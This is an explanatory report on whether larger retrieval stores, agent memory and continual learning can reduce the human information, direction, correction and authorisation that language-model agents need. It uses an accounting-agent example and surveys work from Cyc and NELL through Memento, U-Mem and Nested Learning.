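# Whether scaling retrieval and memory lets language model systems work without human input

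## What retrieval, memory and human input mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a token) from the text before it. Retrieval and memory give it information that its training left out. Retrieval lets it search a collection of documents while it works, and memory lets it keep notes on its own past work and read them later. The question is whether such a system can work without people if the documents and notes grow large enough and it becomes good enough at learning from them.

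"Without people" can mean several things, because people give a system different kinds of input. A person may tell the system a fact it lacks, set its task, point out a mistake, or approve a payment. A larger archive might remove the need for a person to supply facts but not the need for one to approve payments. Researchers also use "memory" and "learning" for several different mechanisms.

### Knowledge inside and outside the model

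Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers called its weights, and the knowledge stored in them is called parametric knowledge. A model uses parametric knowledge when it names the capital of France without being given a document. After training, the weights don't change until someone trains the model again, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls models frozen snapshots of world knowledge. The snapshot doesn't include last week's prices or a company's private files.

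An external store is a body of documents or records outside the model's weights that a system can search as it works. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a language model to a copy of Wikipedia and called the combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name still in use. Part of the appeal is that anyone can read the passage behind an answer and correct or replace it without retraining the model, whereas a fact in the weights isn't stored as text that an editor could find and change.

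### Retrieval step by step

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes two phases of retrieval-augmented generation, one that prepares the documents in advance and one that runs each time a question comes in.

To prepare documents for retrieval, software first cuts each one into short passages, called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Chunk sizes now vary, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 tokens as the typical range. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens, with each chunk repeating the last tenth or so of the one before, so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. Size matters because a very small chunk can separate a figure from the heading that explains it,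 while a very large one surrounds the figure with text about other things.

A second model, the embedding model, then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. It is trained so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. "The supplier raised its prices" and "the vendor now charges more" share almost no words, but their vectors should be similar. The system stores the vectors in an index built for fast comparison.

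When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*. The system compares *q* with the vector *x* of each chunk, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *x*) = (*q* · *x*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*x*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the *k* chunks with the highest values. Comparing the question with millions of chunks one by one is slow, so large systems usually run an approximate search that examines only the parts of the index most likely to contain relevant chunks. This is faster, but as *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) points out, it can miss a relevant chunk.

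Searching by similarity of meaning also works poorly for invoice numbers, which need an exact match, so van Duijn and colleagues recommend using a keyword index alongside the vectors. They also recommend using a second, slower model to reorder the best hundred or so candidates, then keeping six to twelve.

The software then copies the selected chunks and the question into the context window, the limited text that a model can take into account at one time. The model writes its answer from this text and its weights.

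In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone asks a financial system by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024, and the search returns three chunks. The first gives the 2023 revenue as $8 million, the second gives the 2024 revenue as $10 million, and the third gives the company's headquarters as Zurich. The model computes the answer, 25 per cent, from the first two chunks, since none of the three states it. The Zurich chunk appears only because the search always returns the top three chunks, whether or not they are useful. If the 2024 figure had been missing from both the search results and the model's weights, the model could not have worked out the answer.

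A good search also needs a good query, and people's questions often make poor queries. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Many systems therefore have the model rewrite the question first or split it into several searches.

### Learning inside the context window

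A model can pick up a task from examples in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains five invoices, each with the accounting code a bookkeeper gave it, and a sixth with no code. A capable model will usually continue the pattern and supply one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, from a prompt to an answer. The examples do not change the model's weights, so the next call can use them only if its prompt includes them again. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation because the software around it resends the earlier turns with each call.

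For a short project, the software may be able to send the model the full history every time. Context windows have grown from tens of thousands of tokens to more than a million in about two years, according to *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026). But a system that works for months will outgrow any fixed window, and the computation needed to process a history rises with the square of its length. These limits explain the interest in keeping records outside the window and fetching only a few at a time.

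### Agents and persistent memory

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, uses a tool, receives the result and chooses again. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, supplies the context, runs the actions and keeps the records. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and puts its contents into the next prompt. The agent consists of both the model and the harness, so a company can change what an agent does and what it retains by changing only the harness.

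Persistent memory consists of records that an agent writes during its work and can read in later tasks. Reading them looks much like RAG, but Omri and colleagues explain that the store has a different origin. Ordinary RAG uses a fixed collection that someone assembles beforehand, whereas an agent's memory comes from its own activity, and the system may add to it, summarise it or rewrite it as the work goes on.

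Du illustrates the use of memory with a debugging assistant that spends a week on one large codebase. Without memory, the assistant has to relearn the folder layout every Monday and may retry a fix that crashed the program on Friday. Memory lets it start from its own notes instead. If a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, the system can keep three records or condense them into one general rule about how this user writes dates. It can also store a working procedure as code and run it again later.

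Designs differ in how they control what goes into the store and what comes out. Some harnesses follow fixed rules, such as deleting records after a set number of days. Others leave the choice to the model, and a few use a model trained specifically to manage its records. A growing memory therefore doesn't necessarily mean less human involvement, since a developer may have written every rule that governs it.

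### A formula for learning

One formula keeps these mechanisms apart. It comes, slightly simplified, from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn on the job. A learner has weights θ and a stored state *s*, which includes its memories and saved procedures. Experience *e* updates them through some procedure *U*:

(θ, *s*) → *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

Retrieving passages from a fixed store changes the answer but not θ or *s*. Writing to persistent memory changes *s* but not θ, and further training changes θ. A system can do both, for instance by keeping notes during the day and training on them at night.

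Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. Keeping earlier abilities matters most when learning changes the weights θ, because new training can overwrite the weights that held an old skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In-context learning alone does not qualify, because what the model learns is lost when the context ends. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also excludes it, but accepts that an external memory can carry a lesson from one attempt to the next without changing the weights.

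A change in *s* is not enough either, because an agent may write a thousand notes without working any better. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a claim of continual learning requires an improvement that lasts through delay and interference, that the system can revise when the world changes, and that carries over to tasks beyond the remembered ones.

The formula does not include the source of *e*, which may be the output of a failed program, which no person had to supply, a reviewer's comment, or a set of model answers that experts wrote. Two agents can have the same weights and equally large memories even if one of them learned everything from a person who checked its work each evening, so the size of *s* does not show how much human input an agent received.

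### Four kinds of human input

In this report, human input covers four things: information (supplying facts), direction (setting goals, including the standard the work has to meet), correction (catching errors) and authorisation (permitting actions). This division is the report's own, and others are possible.

An imaginary agent closes a company's accounts each month. It gathers the invoices, estimates the bills that have not yet arrived, checks the totals against the bank statement and prepares the final figures.

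In September the agent finds no invoice from the cleaning contractor. The accountant has information that explains this. The contractor has switched to quarterly billing, so September's cost is real but will be billed later. If a contract or an email in the external store records the change, the agent can find it by searching, without the accountant's help. If the two firms agreed on the change by telephone and nobody wrote it down, a larger store won't help, and someone has to tell the agent.

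The agent also needs to know how exact the figures must be. Accountants call an error material when it is large enough to affect what a reader of the accounts would decide. Is €500 material here, or €50,000? Somebody has to draw the line, and that is direction. Old files may show where the company drew it last year. They do not settle whether the same line still suits a company that has just taken on a large loan and has a bank reading its figures. (In the *Continual Learning Exam*'s ranking of learning abilities, only the highest of five tiers has the agent choosing its own research goals; below it the goals come from outside.)

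In October the agent records the purchase of a delivery van as a repair. The amount is right and matches the bank statement, so checking the totals doesn't reveal the mistake. The accountant notices that the van is an asset, whose cost the company should spread over several years, and corrects the entry. The agent can save this correction in its persistent memory and record the next van as an asset. *s* has then changed, and the experience behind the change came from a person.

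Finally, the finance director signs off the accounts. Her approval permits the company to issue them and makes a named person answerable for them, even if it adds no facts and corrects no entries.

A single remark can contain several kinds of human input. For example, "The van is an asset, so go ahead and rebook it, and from now on show me anything above €10,000" contains a correction, a permission and a new standard. Separating the kinds is still useful because a system might stop needing one long before it stops needing another.

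### Could and should

People often confuse two questions about each kind of input: whether the system could do the work without it, and whether anyone should allow that.

The first question is about capability, and a trial could largely answer it. The company could withhold the accountant's corrections for six months, then have an outside auditor check the books and count the material errors. The second also depends on how much harm an error would do, who would bear that harm, whether anyone could undo it, and who would have to answer for it. A trial can measure the error rate, but it can't settle what rate the company, its lenders or its tax authority ought to accept.

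The answers can differ in either direction. A company may reasonably let the agent post small entries without review even though it gets some of them wrong, because the mistakes are easy to correct the next month. The same company may still insist on the director's signature after the agent has gone two years without an error. The answers differ most for authorisation. Software that has the password to the filing system can submit accounts that nobody has approved, so in that narrow sense it can already do without the director. Whether it should is a question about responsibility, which having the password does not settle.

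## The view that a growing external store is enough

On the most optimistic view, a person has to tell a system something only once, provided the system records it and finds it again when it matters. The accountant in the earlier example explains the switch to quarterly billing in September and never has to repeat it, so each month she has less left to explain. If the agent can also search the company's whole archive, it should need people less and less, even if nobody changes the model's weights.

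The argument combines an old claim, that competence consists mostly of knowledge, with a recent one, that software can now collect and maintain that knowledge by itself.

### The knowledge principle

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", meaning the facts, methods and rules of thumb of its field. They drew this principle from the programs built since the 1960s, when most AI researchers expected better methods of reasoning to make programs intelligent.

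Their clearest example is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allow 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut the number to 14,715,814, and rules for reading a mass spectrum (a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments) cut it to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry reduced it to 1,074,648. The builders then added rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, which left only one structure, so a better search method could not have narrowed the results further.

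Lenat and Feigenbaum expected each added piece of knowledge to be worth more than the last until the program matched an ordinary practitioner, which for many narrow tasks takes only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules. After that, they expected new rules to cover mostly rare cases. This is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without people, because companies keep experts on call for rare cases.

Programs with narrow knowledge also fail abruptly on problems outside their subject. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore wanted to add the everyday knowledge that people share and rarely state, which they estimated at about a million items.

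They went further and proposed that strategies for reasoning are themselves pieces of knowledge, a hypothesis called "Knowledge is All There Is". If that is right, a fixed program with a growing store would be enough, because anything the program lacked would be knowledge that could be added to the store.

Their plan for filling the store had three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand. Once the program knew enough to understand text, it would learn faster by reading. When it had caught up with human knowledge, it would have to make its own discoveries. They estimated that the first stage would take a decade, $50 million and about two person-centuries. They predicted that even then people and programs would work as partners, each doing what they did best.

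### Cyc and the Never-Ending Language Learner

Lenat had begun building such a store, called Cyc, in 1984. His staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each writer assumed readers already knew. A sentence about smelting, for instance, implies that the metal produced is worth more than the coke and ore used to make it. In *CYC* (1995), Lenat put the effort by then at one person-century, most of it spent writing down knowledge, including about a million handmade axioms. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives a later total of 2,000 person-years, ten times the 1987 estimate. The comparison is rough because Cyc eventually grew to millions of items.

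Cyc's staff found ways to save labour. They would have needed about a hundred million rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they pointed Cyc to the Linnaean classification and added a single rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. Other tools warned them when a new entry seemed to contradict an old one. But after four decades the work still depended on logicians and programmers, although the plan had been for reading to take over after about ten years.

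Cyc gave only partial support to the idea that knowledge is all a system needs. By 2019 it relied on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules to draw conclusions from its entries. People had to write each module, even if, as a defender could argue, a module is itself a piece of knowledge. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) finds that even with these modules Cyc was missing the bigger picture, and that work of this kind generally did not lead to systems that act in the world to achieve goals.

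A group around the computer scientist Tom Mitchell tried out the reading stage with the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which began reading the web around the clock in January 2010. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL had by then collected 120 million beliefs, such as servedWith(tea, biscuits), each with a confidence score, and that it could also infer beliefs it had not read and invent new types of relation.

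No team could have typed in 120 million beliefs, so reading clearly saved a great deal of labour. According to Mitchell in *Never Ending Language Learning*, NELL started with a list of categories and relations and about a dozen examples of each, and it had occasional contact with human trainers. According to Mitchell's slides, trainers gave an average of 2.4 pieces of feedback a month on each category or relation between 2010 and late 2014. People had mostly stopped supplying individual facts, but they still gave direction, by choosing which kinds of fact to collect, and correction. People had also written most of the web pages NELL read, though not for NELL.

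Current language models learn much of their everyday knowledge from training text, without anyone entering it as axioms. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) reports great progress on many of the uses first planned for Cyc, including translation and speech understanding. It adds that researchers have not settled how far a system can get without a common-sense store like Cyc's. This history supports the knowledge principle more than it supports any particular way of acquiring the knowledge.

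### Three budgets and four failures

Training cannot supply this morning's bank balance or a contract signed last week. Qiu (2026) argues in *Context Scaling* that many failures of deployed systems come from missing information of this kind rather than weak reasoning. Qiu calls the effort to supply this information context scaling.

Qiu writes a model as *P*θ(*d* | *c*), the probability of a decision *d* given the context *c* and the weights θ. A developer can then spend on any of three budgets:

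- The training budget, *B*θ, pays for better weights.
- The decision-time budget, *B*d, pays for more computation on a single decision, for example to draft several answers and check them.
- The context-infrastructure budget, *B*c, pays for whatever brings outside information into the context, such as search indexes, memory and connections to other software.

To find out what one budget contributes, an experimenter holds the other two fixed. Qiu defines the value of a context *c*, compared with a baseline context *b*, as the difference in expected results:

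*V*(*c*; *b*) = E[*U* | *c*] − E[*U* | *b*]

*U* measures how well the task went. If an agent codes 90 of 100 invoices correctly with the suppliers' contracts in its context, and 70 without them, the contracts have a value of 20 correct invoices per hundred for that model and task. The value can be negative, because irrelevant text can make results worse.

Qiu distinguishes four failures that can stop a fact from improving a decision. The cleaning contractor's new contract can illustrate each one. In an availability failure, the contract sits in a mailbox that the agent has no permission to open. In a fidelity failure, the agent gets a summary that mentions quarterly billing but leaves out an exception for window cleaning. In a selection failure, the full contract is in the store, but the search fills the context with older contracts from the same firm. In a utilisation failure, the right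 clause is in the context, but the model still books the cost wrongly.

A larger store helps mainly by making more information available. It can make the right information harder to select, since there is more to choose from, and how well the system uses what it retrieves depends strongly on the model.

Qiu expects spending on the representation and selection of context to lose value in many cases as models improve. Engineers now write many rules for cutting up, ordering and summarising documents, and better models should learn to do much of this themselves. He expects spending on acquisition and persistence (reaching current information and keeping it) to hold its value to the extent that a task depends on such information, because training can't supply the balance of an account the model can't see. If he is right, the store will outlast much of the human engineering around it, but somebody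 will still have to give the system access to private records.

*Context Scaling* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, though it cites one in which results kept improving as the store grew. Qiu says there would be no reason to treat context scaling as a separate programme if a larger context budget brought no gain in controlled comparisons with the other two budgets matched.

Qiu assigns goals, planning and the choice of actions to agentic decision-making, which he treats as broader than context scaling. His claims for context therefore do not cover deciding how large an error in the accounts must be to count as material.

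### The memory cycle

If people had to maintain the store, they would only have replaced one kind of work with another. The optimistic view therefore depends on agents that maintain their own records through a cycle of writing, indexing, retrieving, revising and deleting.

The accountant's correction about the delivery van shows what each step involves. To write the note, the agent must decide what the lesson was. "The October van is an asset" is too narrow ever to apply again, and "everything from the vehicle dealer is an asset" is so broad that the agent will misfile the next oil change. Indexing attaches whatever will help a later search find the note, usually a vector and often a date and a source. Retrieval has to connect the forklift the company buys in March with the note about the van. The agent must revise the note if the company starts treating all equipment under €2,000 as an ordinary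 expense. Deletion removes notes that no longer apply or never helped.

Developers have automated all of these steps, and *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several of the systems. Mem0 can add, update or delete a record, or leave the store as it is. MemoryBank lets old and little-used records fade on a schedule modelled on human forgetting, and reinforces facts that matter to the user. But Zhou and colleagues warn that most systems keep adding cases without selecting among them, until the extra searching outweighs the benefit, a problem researchers had described in 1993.

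Automatic revision also needs safeguards. Qiu recommends storing the source and version of each record and keeping a way to restore earlier versions, since an error in a summary can otherwise persist in every later session.

### Learning from cases with frozen weights

Zhou and colleagues' agent, Memento, shows how a store can change an agent's behaviour without changing the weights of its language models. The agent answers research questions with the help of the web. One language model writes a plan, and a second carries it out with search engines, code and other tools. Its store is a growing case bank, in which each case consists of a task, the plan for it, and a mark of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

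Suppose Memento once worked out which of two novelists was born first, with a plan that looked up each birth date separately. Memento is then asked the same question about two film directors. It compares the new question with its stored tasks, retrieves the novelist case and adds it to the planner's prompt. The planner writes a similar plan, a second model carries it out, and Memento stores the result as a new case. Memento also keeps failed cases, to show the planner what to avoid.

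Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour with a formula:

π(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σ μ(*c* | *s*, *M*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

Here *s* is the current task, *M* is the case bank and *a* is the plan, and the sum runs over every case *c* in the bank. μ is the probability of retrieving case *c*, and *p* is the probability that the language model writes plan *a* after seeing the task and that case. The language model is frozen, so *p* never changes, and any improvement has to come from better cases in *M* or a better choice among them.

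Memento has two versions that choose cases differently. One takes the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one, as ordinary retrieval does. The other uses a small neural network, *Q*(*s*, *c*), to estimate how likely case *c* is to be a good reference for task *s*. Training raises the estimate for the case the planner saw after a success and lowers it after a failure. "Frozen weights" is therefore accurate for the language models but not for the whole agent. The network has only two layers, so training it takes very little compute compared with training a language model.

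Retrieving four cases gave the best average result, and retrieving more, up to 32, brought no further gain. The bank can therefore keep growing while the prompt stays short, provided the system chooses cases well.

The method needs each attempt to be marked as a success or failure. This is easy for benchmark questions, which come with reference answers. Most of an accountant's entries have no reference answer, and in many offices a person would have to mark them.

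### An agent that looks for what it lacks

Memento learns from whatever tasks it is given. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, call such agents passive, and they built U-Mem, an agent that searches for knowledge when it fails. They argue that an agent can learn most from its failures but has trouble explaining them, because it still lacks the knowledge it was missing when it made the mistake. It needs a correct solution to compare with its own.

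To keep costs down, U-Mem first asks a stronger language model, called the teacher, for that solution. If the teacher fails, U-Mem lets it try again with tools such as a code interpreter. The design calls for a human expert only if this also fails. The agent then compares the correct solution with its own attempt and writes notes, which are either general procedures for a type of problem or warnings about particular errors. It adds a note to memory if the content is new, and merges it with an existing note if it improves on that note.

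Judging which notes help is harder than it looks. A useless note may accompany an easy success, and a useful one may accompany a failure on a very hard task. For tasks with checkable answers, U-Mem therefore compares the agent's score with the notes to its score without them:

*r* = *S*(with notes) − *S*(without notes)

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a note gets credit only when the agent would have failed without it. U-Mem estimates each note's value and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a new note starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, and the feedback noise also has a variance of 1. One success that depended on the note raises the estimate to 0.5 and lowers the estimate's variance to 0.5.

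U-Mem uses Thompson sampling to choose notes for a task. It draws a random value for each note from that note's estimated range and combines this with the note's similarity to the task. An untested note has a wide range, so the draw is sometimes high enough for U-Mem to try it. Without the random draw, U-Mem would always choose old notes with good records over new ones.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues replaced the human expert with another language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which made the tests easier to repeat. The tests do not show how the design would work with real experts, who may take days to answer and may disagree.

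People also contribute less visibly, by supplying correct answers. On tasks with checkable answers, U-Mem scores its attempts against known correct ones and uses the scores to decide when to ask for help. The accounting agent that booked a van as a repair had no answer key, and its totals matched the bank statement, so it had no reason to ask anyone. Qiu similarly argues that coding agents can easily check their work by running tests, whereas negotiation and strategic decisions have no such check.

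The optimistic view could still plausibly be right, because U-Mem consults a teacher model before it consults an expert. If the teacher model can answer most questions, and the agent keeps every answer that an expert does give, it should need experts less often over time. This argument is weakest for the most capable model available, which has no stronger teacher. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw the same difficulty at the limit of human knowledge, where a program can no longer learn from people's answers.

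### Text instead of weights

Letta, a company that develops agents with memory and so has a commercial interest in the question, argues that agents should learn mostly in text rather than in their weights. An agent's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights, so two copies of one model can act like different agents if their contexts differ. A developer can therefore improve an agent by improving its text. People can read that text, correct it, restore an earlier version or move it to another company's model. A change to the weights is much harder to inspect, and it becomes useless once the operator switches to a new model.

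Letta's argument also bears on human labour, because training a model takes careful data selection, oversight and testing, which nobody could repeat each time one agent has something to learn. An operator with millions of users would also have to train a separate version for each or mix their private data in shared weights. A written note avoids both problems. It can also record what a reviewer said, while reinforcement learning often reduces an attempt to a single score.

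Letta admits that models reason less well as their context windows fill, that summaries can drop important details without warning, and that current models would need training to readily rewrite their own instructions. It also expects agents to eventually transfer their text memories into weights, mainly for efficiency, so even this vendor doesn't argue for leaving a model fixed forever.

Some people in the industry doubt that lasting learning will remain an obstacle. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He referred to "some evidence" but, in the words quoted, did not describe it. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither specified in these remarks whether the solution would lie in text or in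 weights, so the remarks support optimism about learning more than the view that a fixed model is enough.

A bolder claim is that developers don't need a separate solution for continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models without continual learning could still transform the world. They might do so with people supervising them throughout.

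### Whether a stored case makes a model better

Transformer compares a model with memory to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, so he can check his notes but can't learn from his mistakes. The same objection applies to any case bank, because storing a solved problem doesn't make the model better able to understand the solution.

Notes can contain methods as well as facts. If U-Mem records a procedure that works, the agent may solve the next problem of that type even though the model itself has not improved. A company that uses the agent to close its accounts has little reason to care whether the model or the notes got better.

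Stored cases can also help with unfamiliar tasks. When Zhou and colleagues filled Memento's bank with cases from four sets of questions and tested it on three others, results rose by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Repeating stored answers could not easily explain this gain.

Another of their experiments is less favourable. Over five rounds on one collection of questions, accuracy rose from 80.46 to 85.44 per cent when the system learned which cases to use. A version with no case memory scored lower in every round but improved slightly more, from 78.65 to 84.47 per cent. By the last round the cases added about one point, so most of the improvement must have had another cause.

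The objection is strongest where the model lacks the background to use what it finds. Zhou and colleagues found that, on expert-level exam questions, tools and planning could not reliably produce correct answers unless the model itself knew enough about the field. This is Qiu's utilisation failure, and adding records does not fix it.

Letta would respond by keeping the records and moving them to a better model. That may well work, but the model is then no longer fixed, and training its successor again requires people to select data, oversee the process and test the result, which learning in text was supposed to avoid.

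## The view that models must keep learning in their weights

Under Letta's plan, people still have to train each new model. Other researchers and commentators think the model should do this training itself, by changing its weights as it works. They accept that a model can get facts from an archive but doubt that it can gain skills that way. They therefore expect people to keep instructing and correcting AI systems until models can update their weights from their own experience.

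### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools to help produce his show, such as by tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, even though short, self-contained text tasks should suit a language model. His main complaint was that the models never got better, whereas his human editors had improved a great deal by noticing small things for themselves, such as what his audience responds to.

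Patel compares written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong. The next student has to play Charlie Parker from the notes. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play this way, because playing takes trying, listening and adjusting.

Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he rewrites a paragraph. That improvement disappears when the session ends. A summary can carry some of it into the next session, but he found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that mistake, so the example is evidence against careless notes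 more than against notes in general. His saxophone example is harder to answer, although playing the saxophone is a physical skill, whereas people can put much of office work into words.

Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. He expected very large effects after that, because copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

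Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a model needs many more examples than a person to learn the same lesson, and one correction about a delivery van may teach it little about forklifts.

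Others expected a solution sooner. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Replying to Patel's essay, a co-writer of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then. In the scenario, a company gives its model extra training every week, and later every day, partly on data from the model's real work. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argues against short forecasts on the grounds that AI companies build many particular skills into a model before release, which would make little sense if models could soon pick up skills at work. This is weak evidence, since a company with a product to sell now would do the same even if the solution were two years away.

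Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of Patel's essay but disagreed about how much human learning differs from model training. He suspects people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could do much the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt thinks these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. He also guessed that some extra training would fix Patel's podcast problems, and that on most tasks in mid-2025 other weaknesses limited models first.

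### Whether a long context could be enough

Patel sets out an objection to his own view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, a model might only need a context window that holds six months of work. Models learn far less from each training example than people do (he puts their efficiency at a millionth of a person's), but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The user only needs the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at that.

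Patel replies that the improvement comes from training models on tasks that software can mark and that many copies of a model can attempt at once. A thousand agents can work on the same programming problem, each with an identical copy of the code. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times, and the founder of a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. An agent in these fields has to learn a lot from a few attempts. AI companies are betting that practice on repeatable tasks will teach models to do that, and Patel treats whether it will as an open question.

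Even if the bet succeeds, a model would lose what it learned in each session unless that learning reached its weights. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computation goes to running models for users. A model's real mistakes show up during this use, but the use currently does little to improve the model. He doesn't think a context window can keep growing to hold everything a model learns this way. People compress what they learn, and he believes the compression helps them apply it to new cases.

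Current models also seem to cope badly with many new facts that depend on one another, even when all the facts are in the context window. Suppose the company in the accounting example buys a competitor that uses another currency and has its own rules for equipment. One note might give the exchange rate, and another the rule that equipment under €2,000 is an ordinary expense. The correct entry for a machine depends on both, and perhaps on a third note about when the acquisition took effect. An accountant who has closed the combined books several times has practised these combinations, but an agent with frozen weights has to work them out again from its notes each month. This argument will weaken if models get better at using long contexts.

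### Learning from results instead of people

Today's models learn mostly from what people have written. David Silver, known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argue in their paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that experience should replace most of this human data. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes a talk in which Sutton presented the paper's ideas. Silver and Sutton expect data from agents' own actions to "dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). Such data would also keep improving, because a stronger agent attempts harder things.

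They expect agents to differ from current systems in four ways. An agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It would act and observe in the world as well as through dialogue. Its rewards would come from the effects of its actions, whereas current training often relies on a person's opinion of an answer. And it would plan and reason from its own experience, without depending only on human ways of thinking.

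The change in rewards has the most direct effect on the need for human input. Suppose the accounting agent estimates September's electricity bill at €1,800. An accountant could judge the estimate reasonable, or the agent could wait for the invoice, see that the bill was €2,050, and learn from the difference without anyone reviewing its work. Real results can replace human correction when they are clear and arrive soon. But an invoice can't show how large an error must be to count as material, so a person still has to decide that.

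### Catastrophic forgetting

A company could in principle keep training its model on each day's work, but the new training tends to destroy old abilities. Even a model with a single weight *w* shows why.

The model's loss (a measure of error) is (*w* − 1)² on the first task and (*w* + 1)² on the second, so it does the first task perfectly when *w* = 1 and the second when *w* = −1. Training on the first task brings *w* to 1. Training on the second task alone then moves *w* to −1, which reduces the second loss to 0 but raises the first from 0 to 4. The second round of training minimized only the second loss, so nothing kept *w* near 1.

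A developer can add a penalty for leaving the old value. The model then minimises

(*w* + 1)² + λ(*w* − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, *w* settles at 0 and the loss is 1 on each task. With λ = 3, *w* settles at 0.5, so the first loss falls to 0.25 but the second rises to 2.25. With only one weight, the penalty protects the old task at the expense of the new one.

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies the idea to a whole network and gives each weight its own penalty. In simplified form, training on a new task minimises

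*L*(θ) = *L*new(θ) + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after the old training, and λᵢ is large if the old task depends heavily on that weight. New training therefore changes mainly the weights that matter less to the old task.

IBM lists two other families of methods. The first, replay, mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. In the one-weight model, replay that trains on both tasks equally reaches the same compromise, *w* = 0. The second family adds capacity, which can remove the conflict. If the model gets a second weight *v* that affects only the second task, the second loss becomes (*w* + *v* + 1)². The model can then keep *w* = 1, set *v* = −2 and do both tasks perfectly.

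Developers already add capacity with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small set of extra weights. These weights take up about as much storage as a short phone video. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would be a clumsy way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

### Nested Learning and Hope

An ordinary language model's attention mechanism relates the tokens in the context window to one another, but it keeps new information only until the context ends. The model's weights stay fixed after training. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) proposed a range of memories between these extremes. They treat a model as a set of smaller, nested learning problems and aim to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

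Their prototype, Hope, passes its input through a chain of blocks that update their weights at different rates. One block might update after every 1,000 tokens and the next after every 10,000. The fast block can adapt to the current document, while the slow one learns patterns that recur over a longer stretch of text.

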